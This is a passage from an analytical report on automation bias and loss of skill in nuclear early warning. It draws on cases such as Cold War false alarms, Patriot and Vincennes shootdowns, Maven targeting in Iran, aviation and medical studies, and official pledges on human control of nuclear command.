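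Soviet forces took some unusual precautions during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. American photographs showed fully armed fighters on alert at a base in East Germany. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes the board's conclusion that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger". But an American intelligence estimate of 1984 had found that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war, and historians still disagree about how frightened they were. Even if the board was right, the armed fighters are evidence that Soviet forces reacted to the exercise, not that they relied on the model.

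RYaN is therefore weak evidence that leaders came to depend on a computer, but better evidence that a government under strain may commission a model to answer a question the available data can't settle.

### The Minot flight, 2007

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The Air Force was retiring the missiles and moving them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. All 12 should have carried dummy payloads, but six still had nuclear warheads. The bomber flew to Barksdale the next day, and an airman there noticed the warheads several hours after it landed. By then they had been without the required security for about 36 hours, and nobody at Minot had noticed they were missing.

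Air Force investigators found that airmen at Minot had come to use an informal schedule instead of the official process for tracking and preparing the weapons. Planners had apparently replaced one set of missiles with another, but not everyone who needed to know about the change found out. The airmen who collected the missiles went to a set that nobody had prepared.

Several later checks should have caught the mistake. The airmen who removed the missiles from storage did not properly inspect the payloads, and the control centre did not check the missiles against its records. One of the bomber's crew then examined only the six missiles on one side, which were harmless. Each group seems to have trusted the work of the previous one. The schedule was also an aid that people acted on without checking, though it involved no clever software.

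Two reviews followed in early 2008. A Defense Science Board task force, led by retired general Larry Welch, concluded that attention to the nuclear mission had been declining for more than a decade. An Air Force review found that nuclear safety was still sound but needed strengthening. Earlier inspections had not exposed how far daily practice at Minot had departed from the written process. Units usually knew when inspectors were coming and could show that they knew the correct procedure, but this did not prove that they followed it on ordinary days.

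The Air Force removed several commanders, stopped storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together, and later created a new command for its bombers and land-based missiles. It also made some inspections less predictable.

Minot is a useful comparison for drift caused by automation because it shows that a nuclear unit can move far from its official procedures for ordinary reasons, such as convenience and declining attention from superiors. If a warning crew's unaided performance fell after it received a new tool, the tool would therefore not necessarily be the cause. The airmen at Minot had stopped following the official process, but there is no sign that they had lost the ability to follow it, so this was not a case of dependence in the strict sense.

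### Were the safeguards good or lucky?

The officials who investigated the American alarms mostly found them reassuring. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the false information and prevented any irrevocable reaction. Brown similarly thought the 1979 alarm had shown that human judgement could override a computer's mistakes.

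The command post crews were plainly experienced at dismissing false signals. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America, besides 3,703 routine ones, and none led to the top-level conference that includes the president. If officers had wrongly escalated such cases even two per cent of the time, on average, the chance of seeing no escalations in 147 cases would have been about one in 20. NORAD and SAC also fixed several of the weaknesses that the June 1980 alarms had exposed.

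The four best-known alarms, in November 1979, on 3 and 6 June 1980 and in September 1983, provide much weaker support. If officers had only a 50 percent chance of rejecting each one, they would still reject all four about one time in 16. The sample is also biased, because if an officer had wrongly confirmed an attack and a nuclear war had followed, nobody might have survived to record it. Missing records bias it further. NORAD kept no records of its minor equipment faults before June 1980, and much of the Soviet record remains closed.

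Other officials were less comfortable. Marshall Shulman, an adviser on Soviet policy, wrote in a State Department (1979) memo that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him. GAO (1985) told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* that the same alarms could have been more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test, and that defence officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual rather than admit that the organisation had failed.

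The two readings are easier to reconcile once we consider what evidence the officers had. In November 1979 the false attack looked realistic, and officers rejected it because they could compare it with sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. In June 1980 they could make the same comparison, and the chip's output was also nonsensical, which made the error easier to recognize. Petrov had no radar confirmation in time and had to rely on his expectations. People were good at overruling the computer when they had separate evidence and knew how to read it. This is a safeguard, but a change in the system might remove it. It was incomplete even in 1980, when the other command posts received most of their radar data only after NORAD had processed it.

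Modern software could weaken the safeguard. If all the sensor data passed through one program, as in the hypothetical case described earlier, a false picture might resemble the exercise scenario more than the random twos. Podvig adds that a telephone call to NORAD might not resolve an alarm if the staff there didn't know how an AI had produced the assessment on the screen. Software could also help, for instance by comparing raw and processed data faster than an officer could. The Cold War cases can't show which effect would be larger, because none of them involved a modern AI system or a crew that had worked with one for years.

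These cases also provide almost no evidence about missed attacks. No real attack occurred, so nobody knows whether the same officers would have recognised one that the computers had overlooked or mislabelled. Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of false data. Brown told Carter that he wanted to make sure repeated false alarms did not cause officers to ignore a real alarm.

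The senators openly acknowledged in 1980 that the warning system was "dependent on computers" and that its task would be impossible without them. The officers could still compare an attack reported by the computers with the direct sensor data, but later crews could lose that skill. None of the inquiries measured how quickly or accurately ordinary crews could make the comparison.

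## Evidence from air defence, targeting, aviation and medicine

Outside nuclear forces, people have worked with automation for decades, and investigators have sometimes been able to examine recorded data, question a whole crew or measure how well people performed without the automation. Air defence is the closest comparison with missile warning because its crews watch radar tracks and may have only minutes to decide whether they are under attack.

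### Patriot crews in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains how crews came to rely on the system's automatic mode. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, an early missile defence system meant for the opening salvo of a nuclear war. Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for crews to manage each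 engagement by hand, so they switched to automatic. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system, then staffed the crews with less experienced people and cut their training. Kahn and colleagues note that by 2002 Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

After the 2003 war, the Army acknowledged in a briefing that officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air "have atrophied" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). This is unusually direct official evidence of skill loss, but it is a judgement rather than a test result, and the Army blamed the focus of the training, not automation.

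This history is one of the closest public parallels to the sequence of drift proposed earlier. The crews' dependence on automation against ballistic missiles was open and probably unavoidable, and the Army put the default mode in writing. But crews also became worse at recognising friendly aircraft, which nobody seems to have planned.

In the first shootdown, the system classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. A British ministerial report quoted in The Register (2004) blamed a failure of the aircraft's identification equipment. It also described the American troops as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and short of equipment that could have helped them.

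Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Soon afterwards, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead. The new safeguard depended on officers remembering, under pressure, which mode the batteries were in.

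The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that automation was one of several causes. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and weak communications left batteries isolated. The Army had also trained operators to trust the largely automatic software. The board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

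Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of fighting, and Patriot batteries shot down two of the aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 flights. But the batteries engaged only 11 targets, nine of them real missiles, so nearly one engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft. Harmless objects outnumber threats even more in missile warning, where crews have tracked thousands of harmless launches and no nuclear attack, so even very accurate software could produce mostly false alarms.

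The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley writes that it did not lengthen their training much and still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of upgraded software, crews continued to make similar errors, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley had warned of these dangers in 1992, so he has some stake in this explanation, but he says a specialist on the Army's inquiry told him that his old paper had predicted everything that happened.

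After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval. This did no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. A nuclear force that had to switch off its warning software in a crisis could not assume that no attack would follow.

### The Vincennes in 1988

Crews can also make fatal mistakes by ignoring correct data from a machine. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had much the same automated functions as Patriot, but Kahn and colleagues point out that the Navy trained its crews to make more of the decisions themselves.

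The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from a joint civilian-military airport. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He found that Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. That is slightly longer than a warning team has to make its first report in Blair's timetable.

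Rogers's crew told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet at around 380 knots. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time. His senior air-defence adviser had a smaller display showing the correct altitude, but did not look at it before passing on a subordinate's reports. He later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led the crew to interpret new information as evidence of the attack they already expected.

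Some of the equipment's output was also misleading. One operator's separate identification device had registered a military signal, which may have come from another aircraft near the airport, because the device kept checking the area where the operator had first pointed it and did not follow the airliner.

The computer's numbering of aircraft may have caused a further mistake. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the Navy's chief historian, Rogers asked about the airliner by its original track number, 4474. The computer had since given that number to an American jet descending far away, so the answer he received accurately described that jet instead of the airliner. Fogarty's timeline partly supports this account. It records that someone on the ship briefly selected track 4474 when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, almost exactly the speed that crew members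 remembered for the supposed fighter. The altitude matches less well, since the distant jet was at 11,900 feet and several of the crew remembered 7,800.

Cox also writes that David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate *Sides*, judged the aircraft to be an airliner but did not pass this on because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its better radar, had better information. If so, the clearest over-reliance on Aegis that day occurred on the *Sides*, which did not have the system. Fogarty's report supports a weaker version, in which Carlson judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention elsewhere.

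Training warning crews to distrust their software would not have prevented this kind of error. A president who hears a 30-second spoken briefing could make the same kind of error, because an officer's summary can be as hard to check as a computer's.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, and helps staff find and rank targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

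Published claims about the time saved vary widely. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), relaying a *Washington Post* report, describes a change from weeks of planning to almost real-time decisions. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* reports that the time to find and strike a target fell from as much as 72 hours to a few hours. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports a drop from 12 hours to less than a minute for delivering targeting information. These figures describe different tasks, and it is unclear whether any includes the time people need to check the result. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

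Republic World also reports that 20 soldiers with Maven did work that took 2,000 people during the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison comes from earlier exercises, not the Iran campaign, and does not show that the two groups did the work equally well. But if a headquarters cut its staff that much, it would have one per cent of the people it needed for the old method, however skilled they were.

Maven had more than 20,000 military users in mid-2025, according to Republic World, and more than 100,000 in September 2026, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). There are some signs of dependence, though wide use alone does not show it. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, whose AI model Claude was part of Maven, and gave them six months to remove it. The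 military kept using Claude in the meantime. One of the *Post*'s unnamed sources said that the Pentagon had become heavily dependent on the platform, and that the government might use its legal powers to keep the technology until a replacement was ready. This could mean that staff could no longer do the work without it, or only that nobody wanted to change software during a war.

The campaign fits Woods's claim that organisations use improvements to work faster. Former officials told O'Connor that the people supervising such systems may be unable to keep up. However, the administration had openly demanded an overwhelming assault, so the faster pace was deliberate, though any resulting dependence may not have been.

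### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was an American war crime.

No published official finding attributes the strike to AI. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not released its report by late September. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike.

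*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes or paraphrases unnamed officials involved in the investigation, who described an accumulation of smaller errors and missed opportunities, including outdated intelligence, compressed planning, cuts to civilian-protection staff and over-reliance on AI. Several other outlets repeated these claims and credited them to Bloomberg, so their reports do not independently confirm them.

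The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By about 2017 walls separated the two, and satellite images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, an analyst noted changes to the site in 2019 in a separate system, but the main targeting database still listed the site as a military facility.

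Before the war, Maven helped staff cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. No member of the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site. Some personnel at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes Palantir's reply that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added tools to look for inconsistencies in the intelligence.

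If the officials are right, this resembles an omission error. But Maven may not have been designed to flag old intelligence, in which case the software could have worked as intended. Outdated records and a rushed review could also have caused the same strike without any AI. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) uses Minab to illustrate the danger of unverified AI assessments in nuclear warning. The reported facts better support a narrower concern, that staff may rely on a tool for a check that nobody has set it up to perform.

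### Review times in Gaza

Reports about Israeli targeting tools in Gaza raise a similar question about how carefully people check a system's output. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of them said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten.

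The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine every target independently.

The two accounts conflict, but a rule requiring examination does not show how long the examination took. Skitka's students also had orders to verify the computer's output, and many did not. But six anonymous officers may not be typical, and an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name may have relied on longer work by someone else. Records of when analysts opened and approved each file could settle much of the dispute, but the military does not seem to have published any.

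### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots offer better evidence about lost skill, because researchers can put them in a simulator and turn the automation off. Stephen Casner and colleagues did this with 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in a 2014 study. Most could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a moving map, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

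A larger study in 2016, by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, found that hand-flying skills also suffer. In the study, 126 airline pilots flew a simulator approach by hand. Recent hand-flying practice predicted their performance better than total experience did. The two results are compatible, since a pilot may still fly adequately but less precisely. Neither study followed the same pilots from before they used automation, so neither measured how much skill any individual had lost.

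Official reviews reached similar conclusions from operational records. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots did so, which meant that even in a heavily regulated industry, officials had identified a loss of practice they could not measure well.

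The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is the best-known example of the danger. Over the Atlantic, ice disrupted the aircraft's speed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall and it never recovered. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cautions against blaming automation bias alone, and Kahn and colleagues also point to a confusing flood of alerts. The pilots had little time to understand an unusual situation, and automation had made such situations rarer.

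Stein also describes a simulator study in which pilots said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but did so when they received one. Warning officers may likewise be sincere but mistaken when they say that they would overrule their software.

### Doctors before and after AI

Some of the most direct evidence of worse unaided performance comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI in the three months before its introduction with those carried out without it in the three months after.

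| Period | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, aided | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point fall in unaided detection was statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the researchers did not assign patients at random to the earlier or later period, so the two groups may have differed. The centres also carried out about 74 per cent more examinations in the later period, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed.

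The last row of the table is another reason for caution, because doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas less often than they had without it three months earlier. Trials have generally found that this kind of AI improves detection, so something else may have changed as well. Doctors may also have become less attentive in both kinds of examination.

Three months seems a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose much skill. They may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to the AI prompting them, a habit that would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A study that took the AI away for several months could test this, because attention should recover faster than skill.

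The figures also show that whether doctors are dependent on AI can depend on the standard they must meet. European guidelines have set a minimum detection rate of 25 per cent for patients aged 50 or older. If that standard applied to everyone in the study, the doctors as a group would have met it unaided before the AI was introduced, but only with the AI afterwards.

In another medical study, summarised by Stein, accurate AI advice improved clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice reduced it by 11.3 points. Explanations of the biased advice made no significant difference. By these figures, a tool would have to be right much more often than wrong to avoid reducing accuracy overall.

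### Nuclear power plants

Nuclear power plants may be a better comparison, because their operators are licensed professionals who rehearse rare emergencies. They also provide some of the best evidence against the view that more automation always leaves operators less able to cope when it fails. In a 2020 paper, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning compared professional operators' performance at different degrees of automation in a full-scale control-room simulator. They did not find the trade-off between routine performance and coping with failures that Onnasch's meta-analysis reported. Onnasch and several colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested that trade-off.

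If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, experiments with students may exaggerate how badly a trained crew would respond to a failure. But American reactor operators must pass an operating test every year, so the results may reflect regular practice more than the effects of automation in general. Reactors can also shut down automatically, which is usually safe, and designers in several countries have aimed to give operators about 30 minutes before they must act. In missile warning, the nearest equivalent to shutting down is waiting, which commanders do not regard as safe if they fear losing their land-based missiles.

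Stein's paper considers a slower kind of nuclear work, the review of safety documents by regulators. A licensing review can last for years and usually passes through several layers of staff who have to write down their reasons, so they have far more opportunity to catch an error than a warning crew has. Stein still worries that reviewers who use AI for routine checks could gradually stop reading the underlying evidence, lose practice and assume that somebody else has checked. Their output would stay the same while they became less able to find mistakes. Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence yet, because regulators have only begun to use such tools.

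It discusses personal accountability as one remedy. In earlier experiments, people who felt personally responsible for their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds, but merely following a procedure did not give the same protection. A signature on a checklist may therefore do little to prevent errors unless the person signing expects to have to explain the judgement.

Much of the work in nuclear command is also slow. Planners prepare strike options long before a crisis, and intelligence staff build up a picture of an adversary over months. Stein's concerns apply better to them than to the crew that has three minutes to report a launch. Slow work and time pressure could also combine, as they may have at Minab, where the reported error was in a database for years before a compressed schedule left no time to find it.

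### How missile warning compares

| Field | Practice without the tool | Feedback on mistakes | Time to decide | Possible cost of one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | Mostly drills | Quick if a friendly aircraft is lost | Seconds to minutes | Everyone on an aircraft |
| Targeting | Varies with staffing and pace | Slow and often disputed | Minutes to weeks | Everyone at a wrongly chosen site |
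| Airline flying | Short periods on many flights | Usually immediate | Seconds to minutes in an emergency | Everyone on an aircraft |
| Colonoscopy | Daily, if some examinations stay unaided | Poor, because a missed growth may stay hidden for years | Minutes | One patient's life |
| Reactor control | Regular simulator sessions | Immediate in the simulator | Often tens of minutes | A major accident |
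| Missile warning | Many harmless launches, but attacks only in exercises | Good for harmless launches, none for real attacks | About three minutes for a first report | Nuclear war, or a missed attack |

Casner's finding probably carries over best to nuclear warning. A warning officer's work is mostly the kind of thinking that gave the pilots trouble, such as keeping a picture of events in mind and recognising when an instrument is wrong. Pilots learn quickly when they have misjudged something. Warning crews get similar feedback on test flights and space launches, so their routine skills may hold up well if they still do some of that work by hand, but they get no feedback on how they would judge a real attack.

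The Patriot crews lost skill because they trained for one threat at the expense of others. Similarly, a warning force that trained mainly for a massive Russian attack might become worse at judging a single ambiguous launch. The automatic firing that killed the F/A-18 pilot is less relevant to American nuclear forces, where a person has to give the order.

Maven is weaker evidence of how quickly dependence might grow in nuclear warning. Targeting staff in the Iran war had hundreds of decisions to make every day, so they could use any time they saved for more strikes. Warning crews have no such backlog of decisions, so their commanders would have less reason to shorten a deadline or cut a post within weeks.

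The size of the colonoscopy effect cannot be applied to warning centres, because searching for growths is too different from judging a launch. The study's design is more useful, because the colonoscopy centres had records of unaided work from before the tool arrived and kept doing some examinations without it. If a warning centre had no such records and did no unaided work, its staff's unaided performance could fall in the same way without any data to show it.

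## What the public record shows about automation in nuclear forces now

Outsiders can't tell whether warning crews have lost skill in this way, but public documents give some idea of the software they work with. These documents vary greatly in strength as evidence, and commentary on AI and nuclear weapons often gives the same weight to a tool in daily use, a contractor's prototype, a request for bids and an outsider's guess.

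### American programmes

| Status | Examples | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Semi-automated missile detection and tracking; AI analysis of data at Strategic Command | Which of the command's staff use AI, and for what |
| Under development | A filter for false missile tracks; AI for monitoring nuclear events | Whether any warning crew has the filter |
| Requested or proposed | A tool that merges data on space and missile threats; AI for studying escalation | Whether nuclear warning crews would ever receive them |
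| Inferred by outsiders | AI that helps to predict or prevent enemy launches | Whether contracts and speeches reflect working tools |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes automation and AI as having been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. Agahi notes that existing early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches.

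Public examples of newer AI doing the warning crew's own job are harder to find. The clearest is a project by the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, which in 2024 was developing machine-learning software (software that learns patterns from examples) to help the US Space Force discard false missile tracks. According to Agahi, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. It is unclear whether crews now use the software.

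The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, a partnership between the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has publicised related work by a data scientist from the Air Force Technical Applications Center. The center runs more than 3,600 sensors and helps check compliance with nuclear treaties. Its analysts look for nuclear events such as test explosions and usually have more time than a crew that must report a launch within minutes.

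A more ambitious project was still only a request for bids in September 2026. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, wanted a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". The software would merge live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and issue alerts with confidence scores. The unit wanted results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. Peck describes the project as missile defence and does not mention nuclear command, but Agahi discusses it as a possible aid to nuclear warning. That use is plausible because both jobs involve tracking missiles.

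The unit wants the software to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". Crews have never been able to do that, but they can compare radar, satellite and intelligence reports themselves, and they could lose that skill if the software did it for them every day. Bidders also have to show improvements in speed and accuracy over "existing baseline systems". A tool could pass that test even if analysts later became unable to work without it.

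In another notice, the Defense Innovation Unit sought prototypes of a "common data fabric", software that would let the separate ground systems of all 13 Space Force mission deltas share data. Deltas are the service's operational units, and one of them handles missile warning. The notice describes operators' reliance on manual coordination as a weakness to remove. Manual coordination is slow, so that may be right, but it could also be the crews' fallback if the shared software failed.

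Depending on its design, the shared software could also take away the kind of separate sensor data that exposed the 1979 false alarm, or give more command posts direct access to that data.

Outsiders have also tried to work out what the Pentagon has not announced. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* uses government documents, contracting records and commanders' remarks to argue that AI is entering "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict or prevent an enemy launch. This is a reasonable way to investigate a secret subject, but a contract can show that the government paid for a tool without showing that anyone uses it.

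### What "integral" means

Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, made the strongest official claim about current use in a written statement to a House subcommittee on 17 March 2026. He said that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". In the same sentence, which Kimball (2026) quotes in full in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, he linked the change to a drive for an "AI-first" workforce and said that the tools helped staff to analyse and interpret "vast data streams".

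This shows that the commander responsible for American nuclear operations regards AI as part of the command's normal work, but not that warning crews use it. Strategic Command also plans operations, tracks the readiness of its forces and studies adversaries, all of which produce large amounts of data.

The word "integral" is also ambiguous. An integral tool might be one whose loss would stop the work, in which case Correll was openly describing dependence, or just one that people use every day and could replace with some inconvenience. The Institute for Security and Technology used the same word to describe older automation spanning decades. A commander asking Congress for money also has some reason to make his headquarters sound modern.

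Correll's statement was about the command's whole mission. In 2024 the command (STRATCOM) had said it was "exploring all possible technologies" to help modernise NC3, but that remark covered only the command and communications network. The two statements therefore don't establish a rapid change since 2024, because the command could have adopted AI widely in its offices while still exploring it for NC3. According to Kimball, Correll's predecessor had already told an audience in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage".

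Correll returned to the subject in August 2026. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he named machine learning and AI as one of three trends changing the strategic environment, alongside information warfare and precision strike. He also warned that other states were investing in ways to manipulate what decision-makers perceive. If so, a crew would have another reason to keep a way to check its software, because an adversary who learned how the software weighed its sources could try to distort its output.

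### Perimeter and the other nuclear states

Russia's Perimeter, known as the "dead hand", is the most famous automated nuclear system. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and engineers, especially Valery Yarynich, whose account David Hoffman used in his book *The Dead Hand* (2009). In that account, Soviet leaders who feared an attack could activate the system in advance. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast the firing order to the surviving missiles. Designers considered a version without a crew but apparently never built it.

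Yarynich thought that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who received a doubtful warning could wait, knowing that others could retaliate if they died. If he was right, automating the last steps of the launch process gave leaders more time to decide. But with the high command silent, the bunker crew would have depended on the system for almost everything they knew about the war outside.

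In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Nobody has publicly established how it works today or whether it includes modern AI. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former American officials, covers why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. If Russia does need one, that would explain why it might keep Perimeter, but not how the system is designed today.

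There is less public evidence about China. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's armed forces describe a move towards launch on warning, which would put Chinese crews under similar time pressure to American ones. But these are a rival's assessments, and a move to launch on warning does not show what software the crews use or how much they rely on it.

For the other nuclear states, the public record contains little beyond statements about human control. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects such statements from all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea. Britain promised in 2022 to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which neither confirms nor rules out such use. In October 2026 an Indian delegate told a United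 Nations committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

### What governments have promised

Despite their similar wording, some of these promises cover only the decision to launch or its execution, while others also cover the information behind the decision. The Arms Control Association's collection includes most of the texts below. The website CustomsMobile reproduces the full American policy that Congress put into law in December 2024.

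| Text | Key wording | Does it cover the launch decision? | Does it cover the information behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes | Yes, where it is "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | No |
| US law, December 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Mainly its execution | No |
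| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" over command, control and communications systems | Yes | Yes, as part of those systems |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Yes | Not expressly |
| Russian treaty report, 2026 | "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" for human judgement | Probably | Unclear |
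| US treaty report, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Yes |

The word "informing" makes the 2022 promise much broader than the one Biden and Xi made. If software wrongly reported an attack and a president freely decided to retaliate, the Biden-Xi commitment would still be met, because a human controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 promise also calls for human involvement in producing the report.

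The Biden administration used almost the same wording in its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the formal statement of American nuclear policy. In 2026 the Pentagon chose to conduct a less formal review of nuclear strategy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). The clearest recent version of the wording is therefore in the American report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

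That report promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing the president's decisions, but omits the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". This may be only a drafting change, and the Arms Control Association treats the new text as reaffirming existing policy. Read strictly, though, the old wording required a person at every critical step, while the new wording might require only a single officer who briefs the president from a computer's summary.

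Neither version defines "in the loop" for tasks that involve informing someone. A 2012 Pentagon definition applies the phrase to weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person could be in the loop for a warning summary by comparing it with the sensor data, or just by reading it aloud.

Congress's wording is narrower. Congress said that AI efforts "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and listed the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders and human action in carrying out the president's decisions. This covers orders sent to launch crews but not warnings sent to the president. It also applies only to AI, so it would not cover software without AI that caused the same dependence.

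The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) is the broadest of these documents, covering whole command systems. In the preamble, the Assembly expressed concern about distorted decision-making and shorter response times. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies that put human control into practice. However, General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and this one made reporting voluntary and let states withhold whatever they thought would harm national security.

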